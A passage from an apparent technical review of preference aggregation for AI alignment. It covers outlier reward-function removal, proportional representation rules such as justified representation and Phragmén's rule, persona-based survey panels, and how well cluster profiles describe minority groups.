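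Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, question the forced choice. A person whose priorities conflict may be unable to answer decisively. If so, a single reward function may describe even one individual poorly.

Strength of preference is another gap. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average reward across different types of user, which a developer would need to weigh a few people's strong preferences against many people's weak ones. Pairing each comparison with a second from the same annotator improves on standard training but doesn't fully solve the problem. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also reports an argument that choices between two responses may not provide enough information to distinguish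 subpopulations with different preferences.

A well-calibrated panel reproduces how the annotators split on pairs like those in the data. But a weight of 0.3 does not mean that 30% of people hold that profile's values, or that anyone does. A developer also can't infer from the panel which views go together, how strongly people hold them, or how many groups with similar views there are. Answering those questions requires several linked answers from each person.

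### Removing outlier reward functions

Because each reward function trains its own chatbot, Halpern and colleagues want to exclude functions so far from the population's views that they might endorse behaviour most annotators would strongly reject. They give each function a *disagreement score* Φ, the chance that it and a randomly chosen annotator prefer different responses in a random pair. Let Φ_min be the lowest score that any reward function could achieve. For a chosen number β of at least 2, a function is an outlier if

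Φ > β × Φ_min + (β + 1)√ε.

Outliers provably make up at most 1/(β − 1) of the panel's weight. The proof starts from the reward function closest to the panel's combined answers. An outlier must be much farther from that function than the average panel member is, and only a few members can be that far away. Removing all the outliers increases the panel's typical gap by at most 1/(β − 1). With β = 5, outliers have at most 25% of the weight, and removing them adds at most 25 points to the gap. With β = 2, the limit is 100%, so it places no restriction on the outliers' weight.

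An outlier function can represent a real minority. Suppose 85 of 100 people agree on every pair, and the other 15 agree among themselves but differ from the 85 on one pair in ten. A panel with one function for each group, weighted 0.85 and 0.15, is perfectly calibrated. The majority's function disagrees with a random person 1.5% of the time, and the minority's 8.5% of the time. With β = 5, the threshold is 7.5%, so the minority's function is an outlier even though it agrees with everyone on 90% of pairs. Removing it leaves only the majority's view in the panel, but raises the squared error from 0 to just 0.00225, because the panel is wrong by 15 points on a tenth of the pairs and right on the rest.

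The removal procedure can also drop functions that are not outliers. It ranks the panel's functions by their distance from the panel's combined answers, then removes the most distant ones, up to 1/(β − 1) of the total weight. If the groups had 80 and 20 people, the minority's function would score 8%, below the new threshold of 10%, so it would not count as an outlier. With β = 5, the procedure would still remove it, because its weight of 0.2 is within the 25% allowance. The procedure uses only the panel, so it can remove a function without anyone asking the annotators whether that function reflects their views.

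The theorem is not very informative for a population that disagrees a lot. No function can disagree with people less often than the majority's choices do, so Φ_min on MultiPref is at least 37%. If β is above 2.7, the threshold is then above 100%, and no function can exceed it. The theorem is most informative where people mostly agree, which is also where a small dissenting group stands out most.

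There are good reasons to remove some functions. One that disagrees with nearly everyone may reflect careless annotators or a fault in training, and others may reflect real but dangerous preferences. But the disagreement score counts only how often a function differs from people, regardless of the subject, so a function that matches the majority on almost everything but favours instructions for making a poison would pass. Using the score to select functions for human review would be safer than deleting them automatically.

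### Prompts to Proxies

In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) use a two-stage method to fit panels of simulated people to survey totals. Each candidate is a language model with a written persona, and its value profile consists of its answers to the survey.

The first stage generates about 300 personas from a bank of attributes such as political ideology, personality traits and attitudes to risk. To increase variety, each round is followed by generating more personas of the kinds whose answers varied most, and adding new attributes for questions on which nearly all the personas agreed. This stage doesn't use the public's answers.

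The second stage chooses the weights by *lasso regression*, which minimises

Σ (public's share − weighted share of personas)² + α Σ |wⱼ|,

where the first sum runs over every answer option of every question used for fitting. The second sum penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero, which removes those personas from the panel. A further penalty keeps the predicted shares for each question adding up to about 100%.

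Wang and colleagues tested this on 14 surveys from the American Trends Panel, the Pew Research Center's survey of US adults. They fitted each panel to 85% of a survey's questions and tested it on the rest. Two baselines used the same regression with different candidates.

| Source of the 300 personas | Average squared error | Typical error per answer option |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts to Proxies | 0.014 | 12 points |
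| A language model asked for diverse personas on the topic | 0.025 | 16 points |
| PERSONA, a set of profiles built from US census data | 0.029 | 17 points |

The regression mattered as much as the personas. On a survey about trust in science, giving all 300 personas equal weight raised the squared error from 0.009 to 0.033. Asking the model to answer as an average American adult, with no personas, gave an error of 0.092. Wang and colleagues also tried generating 1,000 baseline personas and picking 300 by k-means on their text embeddings, but this did not clearly help. They suspect the clusters reflected the personas' wording more than their likely answers.

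The panels are fairly large. On average, 106 of the 300 personas kept some weight, for surveys with about 99 questions each. Adding one artificial respondent who spreads their answer evenly over the options cut this to 52 and slightly reduced the squared error. The regression also allows negative weights, which can improve the fit but can't represent shares of a population. A developer who wants to use the panel as a set of value profiles would have to rule out negative weights, which might make the fit less accurate.

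A good fit is also weak evidence that the right personas are on the panel. In a simulation, Wang and colleagues built an artificial population from some of their own personas, so they knew which ones the regression should choose. It mostly found them when it had plenty of questions. With fewer questions it chose more of the wrong personas, but its predictions got only slightly worse. In real data from Hong Kong, personas written for the United States, once reweighted, had a lower average error than personas written for Hong Kong, although the local personas did better more often on questions where the two populations differed most. A later section examines whether a simulated person's answers fit together as a real person's do.

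Wang and colleagues limit their claims to new questions within the same survey. Surveys often include several similar questions, so a random split can put questions much like the test questions among those used for fitting. In a harder test, the panels were fitted to questions about general attitudes, religion and ethics, then tested on political questions. For Great Britain, the squared error was 0.025, compared with 0.014 when the questions were split at random. Chatbot users ask about far more topics than any one survey covers, so a developer would need answer shares from many surveys before relying on such a panel.

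## When minority views drop out

Leaving out a group that makes up 5% of the population changes any answer share by at most five percentage points. The panels that Wang and colleagues fitted to US surveys were typically off by 12 points per answer option, so a developer who checks only the overall answer shares could lose such a group without noticing. The group can be lost at several stages, from data collection to the panel's use.

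### Where the losses happen

Suppose 100 people in a population of 1,000 want chatbots never to act like a friend. If people who dislike chatbots don't volunteer to rate them, the survey may include none of the 100. Sana and colleagues treat biased participation as a separate problem from a lack of variety in the feedback or in a model's outputs. No later step can fix the absence of a whole group, because weighting requires at least one respondent from that group and voting rules protect only people who vote.

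Even if all 100 take part, they may fall below the quota, which is 111 for a panel of nine. A strictly proportional rule may then leave them out, though it may also include them if nobody else has a better claim to the last place.

With ten places the quota is exactly 100, so a group of 100 has a claim to a place only if all its members accept the same candidate. If 50 of them accept only a profile that never expresses affection, and the other 50 accept only one that keeps reminding users it is a machine, neither half meets the quota. A long list of narrowly worded candidates is therefore riskier for small groups than for large ones, since a group of 400 could split evenly among four candidates and still meet the quota for each.

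Distance-based methods can also lose a group that lies close to a larger one. People who want an AI companion and people who object to the idea both write about loneliness and friendship, so an embedding that mostly captures wording may place them close together. k-means may then merge the two groups, whatever their sizes. Fairness guarantees for clustering don't help, because they rely on the same faulty distance, which makes the group appear to have a profile nearby already.

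Finally, a minority group may have a profile on the panel and still have no influence. If the ten panel members decide every response by majority vote, one profile changes the result only when the other nine are almost evenly split.

### How many places a small group needs

Under a rule that satisfies justified representation (JR), a group that makes up a share s of the population has a claim to representation if the panel has at least 1/s places. The table compares this with a random draw.

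| Group's share | Places needed under JR | Places needed if the group splits evenly between two candidates | Random draw with a 95% chance of including a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 20 | 29 |
| 5% | 20 | 40 | 59 |
| 1% | 100 | 200 | 299 |

Justified representation (JR) requires only that one member of a group accept a profile on the panel. If one person in a group of 100 also accepts a popular profile that is chosen, the other 99 may have no profile they accept. A group can be sure of getting its shared profile only if its members accept no others.

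A developer also needs a margin for sampling error. If 10% of a large population hold a view, a random sample of 1,000 will contain fewer than 100 of them nearly half the time, and the group is then not guaranteed a place on a panel of ten. With twelve places, the group needs only 84 people in the sample to be guaranteed one, and the risk of falling short drops to about 4%.

Some elections use a lower bar, the *Droop quota*, under which a group needs more than n/(k + 1) people. For a panel of three, this is just over a quarter of the population instead of a third. *Justified Representation* (2025) notes that national elections in Australia, Ireland and Malta use it. It makes the most difference when there is only one place, because JR with the usual quota then protects only a candidate whom everyone accepts, while the Droop version protects any candidate whom a majority accepts. According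 to *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (2026), Proportional Approval Voting and the Method of Equal Shares can also meet guarantees such as extended justified representation with the Droop quota, so a developer might as well adopt it. But it does little for small minorities. A group of 11% needs a panel of nine instead of ten, and a group of exactly 10% still needs a panel of ten.

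### An audit of twelve deliberations

In *Question the Questions*, De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025) checked how often panels chosen by people satisfy JR. Each panel is a set of questions for experts. In a deliberative poll, citizens discuss an issue in groups of about ten and propose questions, and a moderator picks the few that the experts have time to answer. They examined eight sessions of a 2023 US event on electoral reform and four sessions of Meta's international forums on chatbots and AI agents. Each session had 48 to 293 proposed questions for 7 to 11 places.

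The audit treats each proposed question as a voter. It assumes that whoever asked a question values other questions according to the cosine similarity of their embeddings to its own. For each unchosen question, it looks for a group in which every member's similarity to that question is higher than any member's similarity to any question on the panel. The *JR value* is the size of the largest such group divided by the quota, so a panel satisfies JR if its value is below 1.

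| Source of the questions | Range of JR values | Sessions that fail JR |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators | 0.74–2.23 | 6 of 12 |
| Random draw (average of 100) | 1.08–1.46 | 12 of 12 |
| Optimised choice among the proposed questions | 0.24–0.53 | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-4o (average of 100 attempts) | 0.55–1.05 | 3 of 12 |
| GPT-4o (best of 100 attempts) | 0.28–0.58 | 0 of 12 |

For the rows that show averages, a session fails if its average is above 1.

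Half of the moderators' selections failed, but some failed only narrowly. In one session, the moderators chose eight of 54 questions, so the quota was 6.75, and the largest neglected group had seven members. Two other failures were equally narrow. The worst failure was serious, with a neglected group more than twice the quota. In three sessions, the moderators did worse than the average random draw.

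GPT-4o received all the proposed questions in one prompt and wrote new ones to summarise them. It beat the moderators on average in ten of the twelve sessions, though a single attempt can still fail. The best of its 100 attempts scored better than the optimised choice in three sessions, the same in three and worse in six, including all four large international sessions. It can beat the optimised choice because a new question may combine several of the proposed ones.

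The optimised panels' low values are partly circular, since the optimiser minimised the same measure that the audit reports. The values stayed low when De and colleagues repeated the audit with other embedding models, but those models could share the same flaw. The team tested cosine similarity on pairs of Quora questions that people had labelled as duplicates or non-duplicates. Duplicate pairs scored higher than non-duplicate pairs about 87% of the time. That is good evidence that the measure detects sameness of meaning, but not that it captures what a participant wanted to hear.

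Blair and colleagues found cosine similarity unreliable as a guide to which opinions people share, and they name this audit as one that depends on it. Questions may be an easier case than opinions. Someone who asks what ranked-choice voting would cost probably wants to hear the answer to any question about its cost. But "How can we stop voter fraud?" and "Why do people exaggerate voter fraud?" would suit very different participants. De and colleagues worked from old sessions, so they couldn't ask the participants, and they list this as a limitation.

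The audit also starts only after participants have ranked questions within their small groups. If a minority lost out in every group, none of its questions would remain, so the audit would have no voter to count for it.

### What representation costs

Guaranteeing representation may mean choosing comments that score lower on other measures. In *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how much lower the scores were for websites that highlight a few comments out of hundreds. They used Remesh data on ten questions about campus protests, with 105 to 310 Americans per question writing comments and voting on some of each other's. For each question and each of three measures, they picked the eight highest-scoring comments. They then picked another eight with the usual procedure for JR, which repeatedly adds the comment that covers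 the largest number of people not yet represented. Once the panel satisfied JR, they filled the remaining places by score.

| Score | People who accept none of the eight comments, without JR → with JR | Questions where the top eight already satisfied JR | Price of JR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of approvals | 18% → 5% | 3 of 10 | 1.05 |
| Lowest approval rate among left, centre and right | 15% → 4% | 5 of 10 | 1.06 |
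| Software's rating of qualities such as respect and reasoning | 5% → 2% | 10 of 10 | 1.12 |

The *price* is the total score without the constraint divided by the total score with it, so a price of 1.05 means giving up about 5% of the score. (For the software's rating, the paper's text reports 1.18, but its figures for the ten questions average 1.12.)

These ratios are far below the worst case. With eight places, the ratio can reach 8 for the lowest-approval score, and it has no upper limit for the software's rating. Revel and colleagues explain the gap by considering people who fall into γ groups, each with a comment that all its members accept. One such comment per group covers everybody, and the other k − γ of the k places can go to the highest-scoring comments, so the ratio is at most k/(k − γ). With two groups and eight places, that is 8/6, or about 1.33.

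On every question in the experiment, one or two comments were enough to satisfy JR. JR is a weak guarantee because the other six or seven places can all go to the majority. The quota was 12.5% of participants, so JR did not guarantee a group of 10% any representation.

Some of the benefit also came from the procedure rather than from JR. On two questions, the most-approved comments already satisfied JR but left 10% and 12% of people without a comment they accepted. The procedure cut these figures to 0% and 1%. A developer who cares about small groups should therefore count the people who accept nothing in a panel, even when the panel satisfies JR.

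The lowest-approval score is an example of *bridging*, which favours comments with support across political divides. Remesh and the fact-checking notes on X use versions of it. Bridging can leave nearly everyone unrepresented, even though it seems to protect minorities. Revel and colleagues construct a case with twelve people in two camps of six. One comment is popular only in the first camp and another only in the second, so each scores zero. Three other comments have the same two supporters, one from each camp. Bridging fills all three places with those comments, so the other ten people have no comment they support.

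### Comparing selection rules

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, tested a wider range of rules on panels of several sizes. They compared the most-approved statements, bridging, a diversity rule that spreads the panel across the range of opinions, JR, and balanced justified representation (BJR), which assigns an equal number of people to each statement. They also added their own rule, DiverseBJR, which follows BJR but avoids statements with nearly the same supporters. All six of their Remesh questions are among the ten that Revel and colleagues used, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

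Two of the six questions were controversial, meaning that five randomly chosen statements left more than 20% of participants with none they accepted. On the other four, random choice left out fewer than 5%, so no rule could improve on it much. On the controversial questions, DiverseBJR typically left out the fewest people when the panel had only two or three statements. Choosing the most-approved statements did no better than a random draw and sometimes did worse, because those statements tended to share the same supporters. Bridging fell in between, and it requires the organiser to know each participant's politics. With somewhat larger panels, the diversity rule could leave out fewer people than JR and BJR. The choice of rule seems to matter most when the panel is small.

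The study's measure of how well the rules serve political groups could hide the loss of a minority. Hafid and colleagues report the median across five self-described groups, from very liberal to very conservative, and it would not change even if the two worst-served groups had nothing they accept. The researchers chose the median so that one badly served group would not dominate the result. That makes it sensible for comparing overall performance but wrong for finding groups that a rule has dropped. They also warn that JR and BJR can miss an opinion that is new but very unpopular.

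Most of the votes in both Remesh studies are predictions. Each participant voted on only a few statements, a model estimated the rest, and the researchers counted any estimate above 50% as approval. Such a model has little data on people with unusual combinations of views, and it may predict that they vote like the people they otherwise resemble. If so, some minority views were missing from the data before any selection rule was applied.

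To check this, Hafid and colleagues repeated the comparison on 174 groups of five people from a virtual citizens' assembly in the UK, where everyone had voted on everyone else's statement. The results were similar, except that the most-approved statement did best when the panel had only one place. This supports the general pattern, but the smallest minority in a group of five is 20%, so the check can't show what happens to a minority of 5%.

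It is also unclear how far these results carry over to panels of people. Most of a population can approve of a single comment about protests, which is why one or two comments were enough to satisfy JR. But few people would accept a stranger's full set of values in place of their own. If a population consisted of eight equal groups, each accepting only its own profile, satisfying JR would take all eight places on the panel, leaving none for other aims.

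### When the majority wins every vote

A panel that includes every minority in the right proportion can still produce a system that doesn't reflect their views. Peters (2024), in *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence*, imagines that 60% of raters strongly dislike emojis in a chatbot's responses and 40% enjoy them. If the raters vote separately on each prompt, the emoji-free response wins every time. Replacing them with a proportional panel of ten, six against emojis and four in favour, gives the same result.

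Training a single reward model on everyone's ratings has a similar effect. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) compares this with a method that learns each group's preferences separately. In a controlled test without noise, learning them separately raised accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

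To fix this, Peters treats the prompts as a series of linked decisions and tracks whose preferences have prevailed so far. Phragmén's rule, in which voters buy candidates with money they receive gradually, also works for decisions. Suppose each of the ten panel members earns one token per hour and a decision costs one token. The six who dislike emojis can afford a decision after 10, 20 and 30 minutes. The four who like them can afford one after 15 and 30 minutes. After half an hour, the panel has decided three prompts without emojis and two with them, which matches the 60% and 40% shares of the two groups.

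Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, prove that this works much more generally. Under Phragmén's rule, if a share α of the voters agree on something in a share β of the rounds, at least one of them approves the outcome in about α × β of all rounds. If emojis were an issue in only half of all prompts, the 40% would be entitled to 20% of the decisions. Nobody has to define the groups in advance. They also adapt Equal Shares and Proportional Approval Voting, which give stronger guarantees in some respects. But Equal Shares requires the total number of rounds in advance, and Proportional Approval Voting requires every vote in advance, so Phragmén's rule is the natural choice for a chatbot that receives prompts one at a time.

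The researchers tested the idea on the Moral Machine dataset, a large collection of people's judgments about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. They trained one model per country, had the models vote on new dilemmas, and combined the votes using the proportional rules. Where the countries disagreed, this gave much more equal results than a single model trained on all the countries' responses.

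Linked decisions can also make use of cases where the majority would be content with several options. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge which chatbot responses were acceptable. Of 107 prompts with three annotators each, 79% had more than one response that a majority accepted. A system that keeps only the top response discards the others, one of which may be the minority's favourite. The sample is tiny, and a majority here means two people out of three, but if the pattern holds, a developer could often satisfy a minority with little loss to anyone else.

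### Obstacles to proportional decisions

When people's tastes are simply opposed, proportional decisions satisfy them less often on average than majority voting does. In the emoji case, majority voting gives users the style they like 60% of the time on average. Under proportional decisions, 60% of users get their way 60% of the time and the other 40% get their way 40% of the time, which averages 52%. Letting each user turn emojis on or off would satisfy everyone, so proportional decisions make the most sense when one choice has to apply to everybody, such as a default setting or a published policy.

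The guarantee also counts all decisions equally. The 40% might win on emojis and lose on everything they really care about.

Training is another obstacle. Peters points out that most preference datasets would need to record which rater made which choice, and that proportionality might be lost when a developer fits a reward model to the results. For example, if responses with emojis win on 40% of training prompts with no visible pattern, a single reward model learns that responses without them usually win, and a chatbot that maximises this reward never uses emojis. A developer could avoid this by holding the vote when the system answers, or by training several reward models.

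*The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial solution for developers who need a single scoring formula. It represents each type of person by an arrow whose coordinates are the weights that person gives to each feature of a response. The usual approach averages the arrows. If 60% of people have one arrow and 40% have its exact opposite, the average is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the majority's arrow. The average points the same way as the majority's arrow, so it ranks every pair of responses as the majority does.

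Their alternative, the *angular mean*, minimises the weighted sum of squared angles to everyone's arrow. In this example, it lies 72° from the majority's arrow and 108° from the minority's. If responses are spread evenly in all directions, two arrows at an angle θ rank a random pair the same way with probability 1 − θ/180°, so the angular mean ranks pairs as the majority does 60% of the time and as the minority does 40% of the time. Baharav and colleagues prove that under this assumption, every type of person gets at least its proportional share of agreement in the long run.

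The result is less satisfying when two groups want opposite things. An arrow 72° from the majority's points mostly towards features that neither group cares about, such as the length of the response, so the minority gets its 40% largely by luck. In tests on three real datasets, people agreed so much that even the plain average gave everyone their share. The angular mean did substantially better than the plain average only on subsets the researchers had selected for more disagreement, and a rule that could adapt to each new set of options did better still.

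### Should every group have a place?

The opposing worry is that these guarantees apply regardless of what a group wants. Under JR, a tenth of the population that wants a chatbot to insult immigrants has the same claim to representation as a tenth that wants it to be tactful about religion. Proportional decisions make this more serious, because a 5% group that wanted instructions for making weapons could be entitled to one decision in twenty.

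A group's size is a poor test of whether its views should be represented. The quota keeps out small extremist groups, which is one argument for it, but it also keeps out small religions and people with rare disabilities, and it admits any extremist group that is large enough.

It is better to screen the candidate profiles than the people. A developer can remove profiles that break a published rule, such as one against helping with violence, and select the panel from the rest. People who wanted a removed profile keep their votes and can still claim a place on the panel for another candidate they agree on. The rule also gives outsiders a reason they can dispute, unlike removing reward functions because they disagree with most people too often.

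However, screening can also remove minority views. Revel and colleagues cite research showing that software for detecting uncivil comments disproportionately flags comments in African American English and comments about experiences of racism. A filter meant to stop abuse may therefore also remove comments from people describing the abuse.

Disagreements about facts need different treatment. Peters asks what proportionality should mean when ratings mix judgments of quality with matters of taste, and suggests that majority rule may be more accurate where there is a correct answer. If 10% of raters believe that a vaccine contains microchips, repeating that claim in 10% of answers helps nobody. A developer could keep proportional rules for tone, values and priorities, and use evidence or expert review to check factual accuracy. Many disputes involve both facts and values, and whoever decides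 which questions count as factual has considerable power over the minority.

The harm a dangerous profile can do also depends on how the system uses the panel. Under majority voting, a dangerous profile with little weight almost never wins. But if the system answers each user from the nearest profile, the dangerous profile fully controls the answers given to the people who want it. Limits on content are therefore most important in systems that personalise their answers or divide decisions among profiles. A developer can see whom these limits affect by running the selection with and without them and checking which groups lose a profile they accepted.

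## How well a cluster centre stands for the people in it

A group can be represented on the panel by a profile that describes its members badly. In the example on the line, the 80 people at 0 and 2 shared a profile that was only one point from each of them. But a real value profile covers many questions, and small gaps on each question add up.

### Averages that describe nobody

In *The "Average Man"?* (1952), Daniels looked for an average man among 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel. Daniels used ten body measurements that matter for clothing design and counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if he was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean. For most measurements, that included 25% to 30% of the men. There were 1,055 men of average height, and 302 of them were also average in chest circumference. Adding sleeve length left 143, and adding crotch height left 73.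 Nobody remained after all ten measurements. Daniels then checked 100 measurements of one of the last two men to drop out, and 38 fell outside the middle 40% of the population.

Twenty-eight men were average on all of the first five measurements. Only about six would have been if the measurements were unrelated, but men who are average in one respect are more likely to be average in another. Even so, body measurements aren't correlated closely enough for any of the men to have been average on all ten.

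Each of Poole and Jahanbakhsh's profiles contains 19 numbers, one for each value. If 30% of people were close to average on each value and the values were unrelated, fewer than one person in eight billion would be close to average on all 19. Real values are correlated, so the true share must be higher, but a profile with 19 average scores probably still describes very few people.

Some averages describe views that no consistent person could hold, which is a worse problem than describing views that few people hold. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. Three judges vote as follows.

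| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority answers contradict each other. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. Suppose the three judges are a cluster and a developer scores yes as 1 and no as 0. The centroid is then (⅔, ⅔, ⅓), which rounds to the majority's answers. Those answers differ from each judge's on one question, while any two judges differ on two. The majority's answers therefore have three disagreements with the cluster in total and each judge's have four, so a developer who only minimised disagreement would pick the contradictory profile.

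A more sophisticated way of combining the answers doesn't remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual views, treat all people equally, apply the same rule to every question and always give a complete and consistent set of answers.

An exception arises when people differ along a single dimension. Suppose the members of a cluster can be lined up so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of people, the person in the middle agrees with the majority on every question, so the majority's answers belong to a real person and can't contradict each other. That person is also the medoid if distance is the number of disagreements, because no set of answers has fewer total disagreements with the cluster than the majority's. The choice between an average and a real member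 therefore matters only when people differ along several dimensions.

### An average, a member or a summary

Choosing a real member guarantees a set of views that somebody holds, at the price of a worse fit. Let c be a cluster's centroid and V the average squared distance from its members to c. For any other profile p,

average squared distance to p = V + ‖p − c‖².

If p is a randomly chosen member, the last term also averages V, so the total averages 2V. The total for the best-placed member is therefore at most 2V. But when people differ on many unrelated questions, nobody is near the centroid, and even the best member's total is close to twice the centroid's.

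A real member also has views unrelated to what the cluster's members have in common. Suppose 30% of the population falls into one cluster because they all want blunt answers, and the cluster's medoid opposes eating meat. A system that uses the medoid's whole profile gives opposition to meat a weight of 0.3, even if hardly anyone else in the cluster shares that view. Drawing a different member of the cluster for each request would avoid this, but the developer would have to store many people's profiles and get their permission to use them.

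Unlike a centroid or a medoid, a written summary can leave out views that the members don't share, or mention that they are divided. But a language model may draw conclusions from the summary that the members reject. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Two think the danger is serious, two think the measure would work and two think the loss of pay is bearable. Nobody accepts all three points, so everyone votes against the sacrifice. If a summary listed the three majority opinions, a model that reasoned correctly from it would support the sacrifice that all three workers oppose.

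### Inferring a profile from ratings

Sorensen and colleagues measured how much information is lost when a written profile replaces a person's actual answers. They prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to write each profile as a bulleted list of general beliefs that could apply in other situations, and allowed it to speculate. A smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, then used the profile to give a probability for every possible answer to a new question. They trained only the smaller model, partly to keep the profiles readable.

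To score a prediction, they took the probability p that the model gave to the person's actual answer and computed −log p, which is 0 for a certain and correct prediction and grows as p falls. The *usable information* in a description of a person is

average score without any information about the person − average score with the description.

Each kind of description had its own predictor, tested on people not included in its training data. On OpinionQA, a set of US political opinion questions, the average score (lower is better) was 0.987 with no information about the person and 0.829 with up to 32 of the person's other answers. The difference, 0.158, measures the usable information in those answers. With the written profile the score was 0.870, an improvement of 0.117, so the profile kept 74% of that information.

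The table gives results for the four large datasets. The percentages are shares of the usable information in people's own answers.

| Dataset | Usable information in own answers | Individual profile | All demographics | 2 cluster profiles | 4 cluster profiles | 8 cluster profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA (political opinions) | 0.158 | 74% | 81% | 56% | 69% | 77% |
| DICES (toxicity) | 0.105 | 71% | 2% | 60% | 88% | 93% |
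| Hate speech | 0.079 | 76% | 4% | −5% | 37% | 46% |
| ValuePrism (moral judgments) | 0.305 | 94% | not collected | 0% | 20% | 23% |

Individual profiles kept more than 70% of the information in people's own answers on all four datasets, but the total was modest. On OpinionQA, the model picked the right answer 52.0% of the time with no information about the person, 60.3% with the profile and 62.3% with the person's own answers.

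Demographics added almost nothing on toxicity or hate speech. On OpinionQA they did better than the value profiles, mainly because they included political ideology and party. Ideology alone provided 0.091 units of information, while sex, race, education and income each provided 0.004 or less. Since ideology is arguably a value itself, this exception is weak support for choosing a panel by age, sex and race.

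The quality of a profile depends heavily on the model that writes it. On DICES, profiles written by two smaller models led to worse predictions than having no information. Sorensen and colleagues also tried two smaller datasets, but the results were too noisy for firm conclusions.

The researchers checked that the predictions followed from what the profiles said. For the question of whether it is moral to refuse a vaccine, one profile stressed individual liberty and another stressed the collective good. The predictor gave "moral" a probability of 92% with the liberty profile and 3% with the other. Gemini had to match each profile to its prediction, and on tests like this it was right between 80% and 96% of the time, depending on the dataset. This is good evidence that a reader can understand what a profile does, but not that people would recognise themselves in one, which the researchers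 leave for future work. They also warn that different values could explain the same ratings, in which case the written profile is partly a guess.

### When a few profiles are enough

To form clusters, Sorensen and colleagues started with 100 randomly chosen written profiles and followed four steps:

1. Predict the answers to every question under each of the 100 profiles.
2. For each person, measure how badly each profile predicts the ratings set aside for fitting.
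3. Search for the two, four or eight profiles that give the lowest total error when everyone uses their best one, replacing one profile at a time.
4. Assign each new person to whichever of these profiles best predicts some of their ratings, then test it on the others.

This clustering method is much like k-medoids, but it uses prediction error instead of distance. It avoids the errors of text embeddings and doesn't require people to have rated the same items. Each cluster's profile started as a description of one rater, so it isn't an average or a summary of the whole group.

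The two DICES profiles differ mainly in how much offensive language a person tolerates. On OpinionQA, the 56% for two profiles comes from the paper's detailed results, while its text gives 51%. One of the two OpinionQA clusters was mostly liberal and the other almost entirely conservative, although the method used no information about people's politics. Each demographic group was split among the four DICES clusters.

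On both datasets, eight shared profiles predicted people better than individual profiles did, which seems odd. One possible reason is that an individual profile may rest on very few ratings and nobody tests it before use, while the method selects each shared profile because it predicts many people well.

Clustering worked much less well on the hate speech and ValuePrism datasets. The ValuePrism result is weak evidence about populations of people, because each "rater" in that dataset is a single value, right or duty. Eight profiles unsurprisingly could not cover the thousands of distinct values there. Hate speech is therefore the only large dataset of people that clustered poorly.

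These results fit the idea that the number of profiles needed depends on how many separate disagreements a population has. If people divide on one issue and everything else follows from it, two profiles are enough. Three unrelated yes-or-no divisions produce eight types of person, and ten produce 1,024. Eight profiles that cover three of the ten divisions give no information about the other seven. Adding questions to a survey doesn't necessarily increase the number of profiles needed, since 77 political questions may mostly measure one division between left and right.

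A developer can find out which situation applies by testing panels of increasing size. The test has to use people whose answers weren't used to choose the panel. The developer uses some of each person's answers to assign a profile and the rest to check how well that profile predicts them. These predictions can then be compared with predictions made with no information about the person and with predictions made from all the answers used for the assignment. If four profiles predict nearly as well as eight, the extra four are probably unnecessary, at least for the average person.

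A profile can improve predictions on average but make them worse for one group than using no profile. If it improves predictions by 0.10 units for 90 of the people assigned to it and worsens them by 0.30 for the other ten, the average improvement is still 0.06. A developer should therefore also report the result for the worst-served group, both among demographic groups and among groups defined by their answers. Examining the tenth of people for whom the panel's predictions are worst is also useful, since they may not share any recorded characteristic.

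This figure can be misleading for two reasons. The worst of 20 small groups will look bad partly by chance, so it is safer to use half of the test answers to identify the group and the other half to measure its result. Sorensen and colleagues also point out that people who are hard to predict may have unusual values or may have answered at random. Asking them a few questions twice would help tell these cases apart.

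### Simulated groups

Some developers have a language model play the people a profile is supposed to represent. The model can then answer new questions without another survey, but its answers may not relate to one another as real people's do.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested this with the World Values Survey, an international survey of social, political and religious values. They simulated ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, in two ways. One was *persona prompting*, in which they told a model to answer as a member of the group. The other used OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model, each fine-tuned on one group's Reddit posts.

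The fine-tuned versions came closer to the real answer shares for eight of the ten groups. The researchers then looked at which answers go together. They computed each group's average answer to each of 175 questions, then correlated these averages across the ten groups for every pair of questions. This gave 15,225 correlations for the real groups and as many for the simulated ones. The table shows how closely the two sets matched, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The last column repeats the comparison for 12 broad topics.

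| Source of the answers | Pairs of questions | Pairs of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned models | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| One half of the real respondents, compared with the other half | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Both methods did very badly, and their ranking reversed, so a developer who compared only answer shares would have picked the method that was worse at reproducing which views go together. The fine-tuned models were slightly better on the *size* of the correlations between questions. The personas that Wang, Khoo and Wang fitted to survey totals could have the same weakness, since their tests compared answer shares one question at a time.

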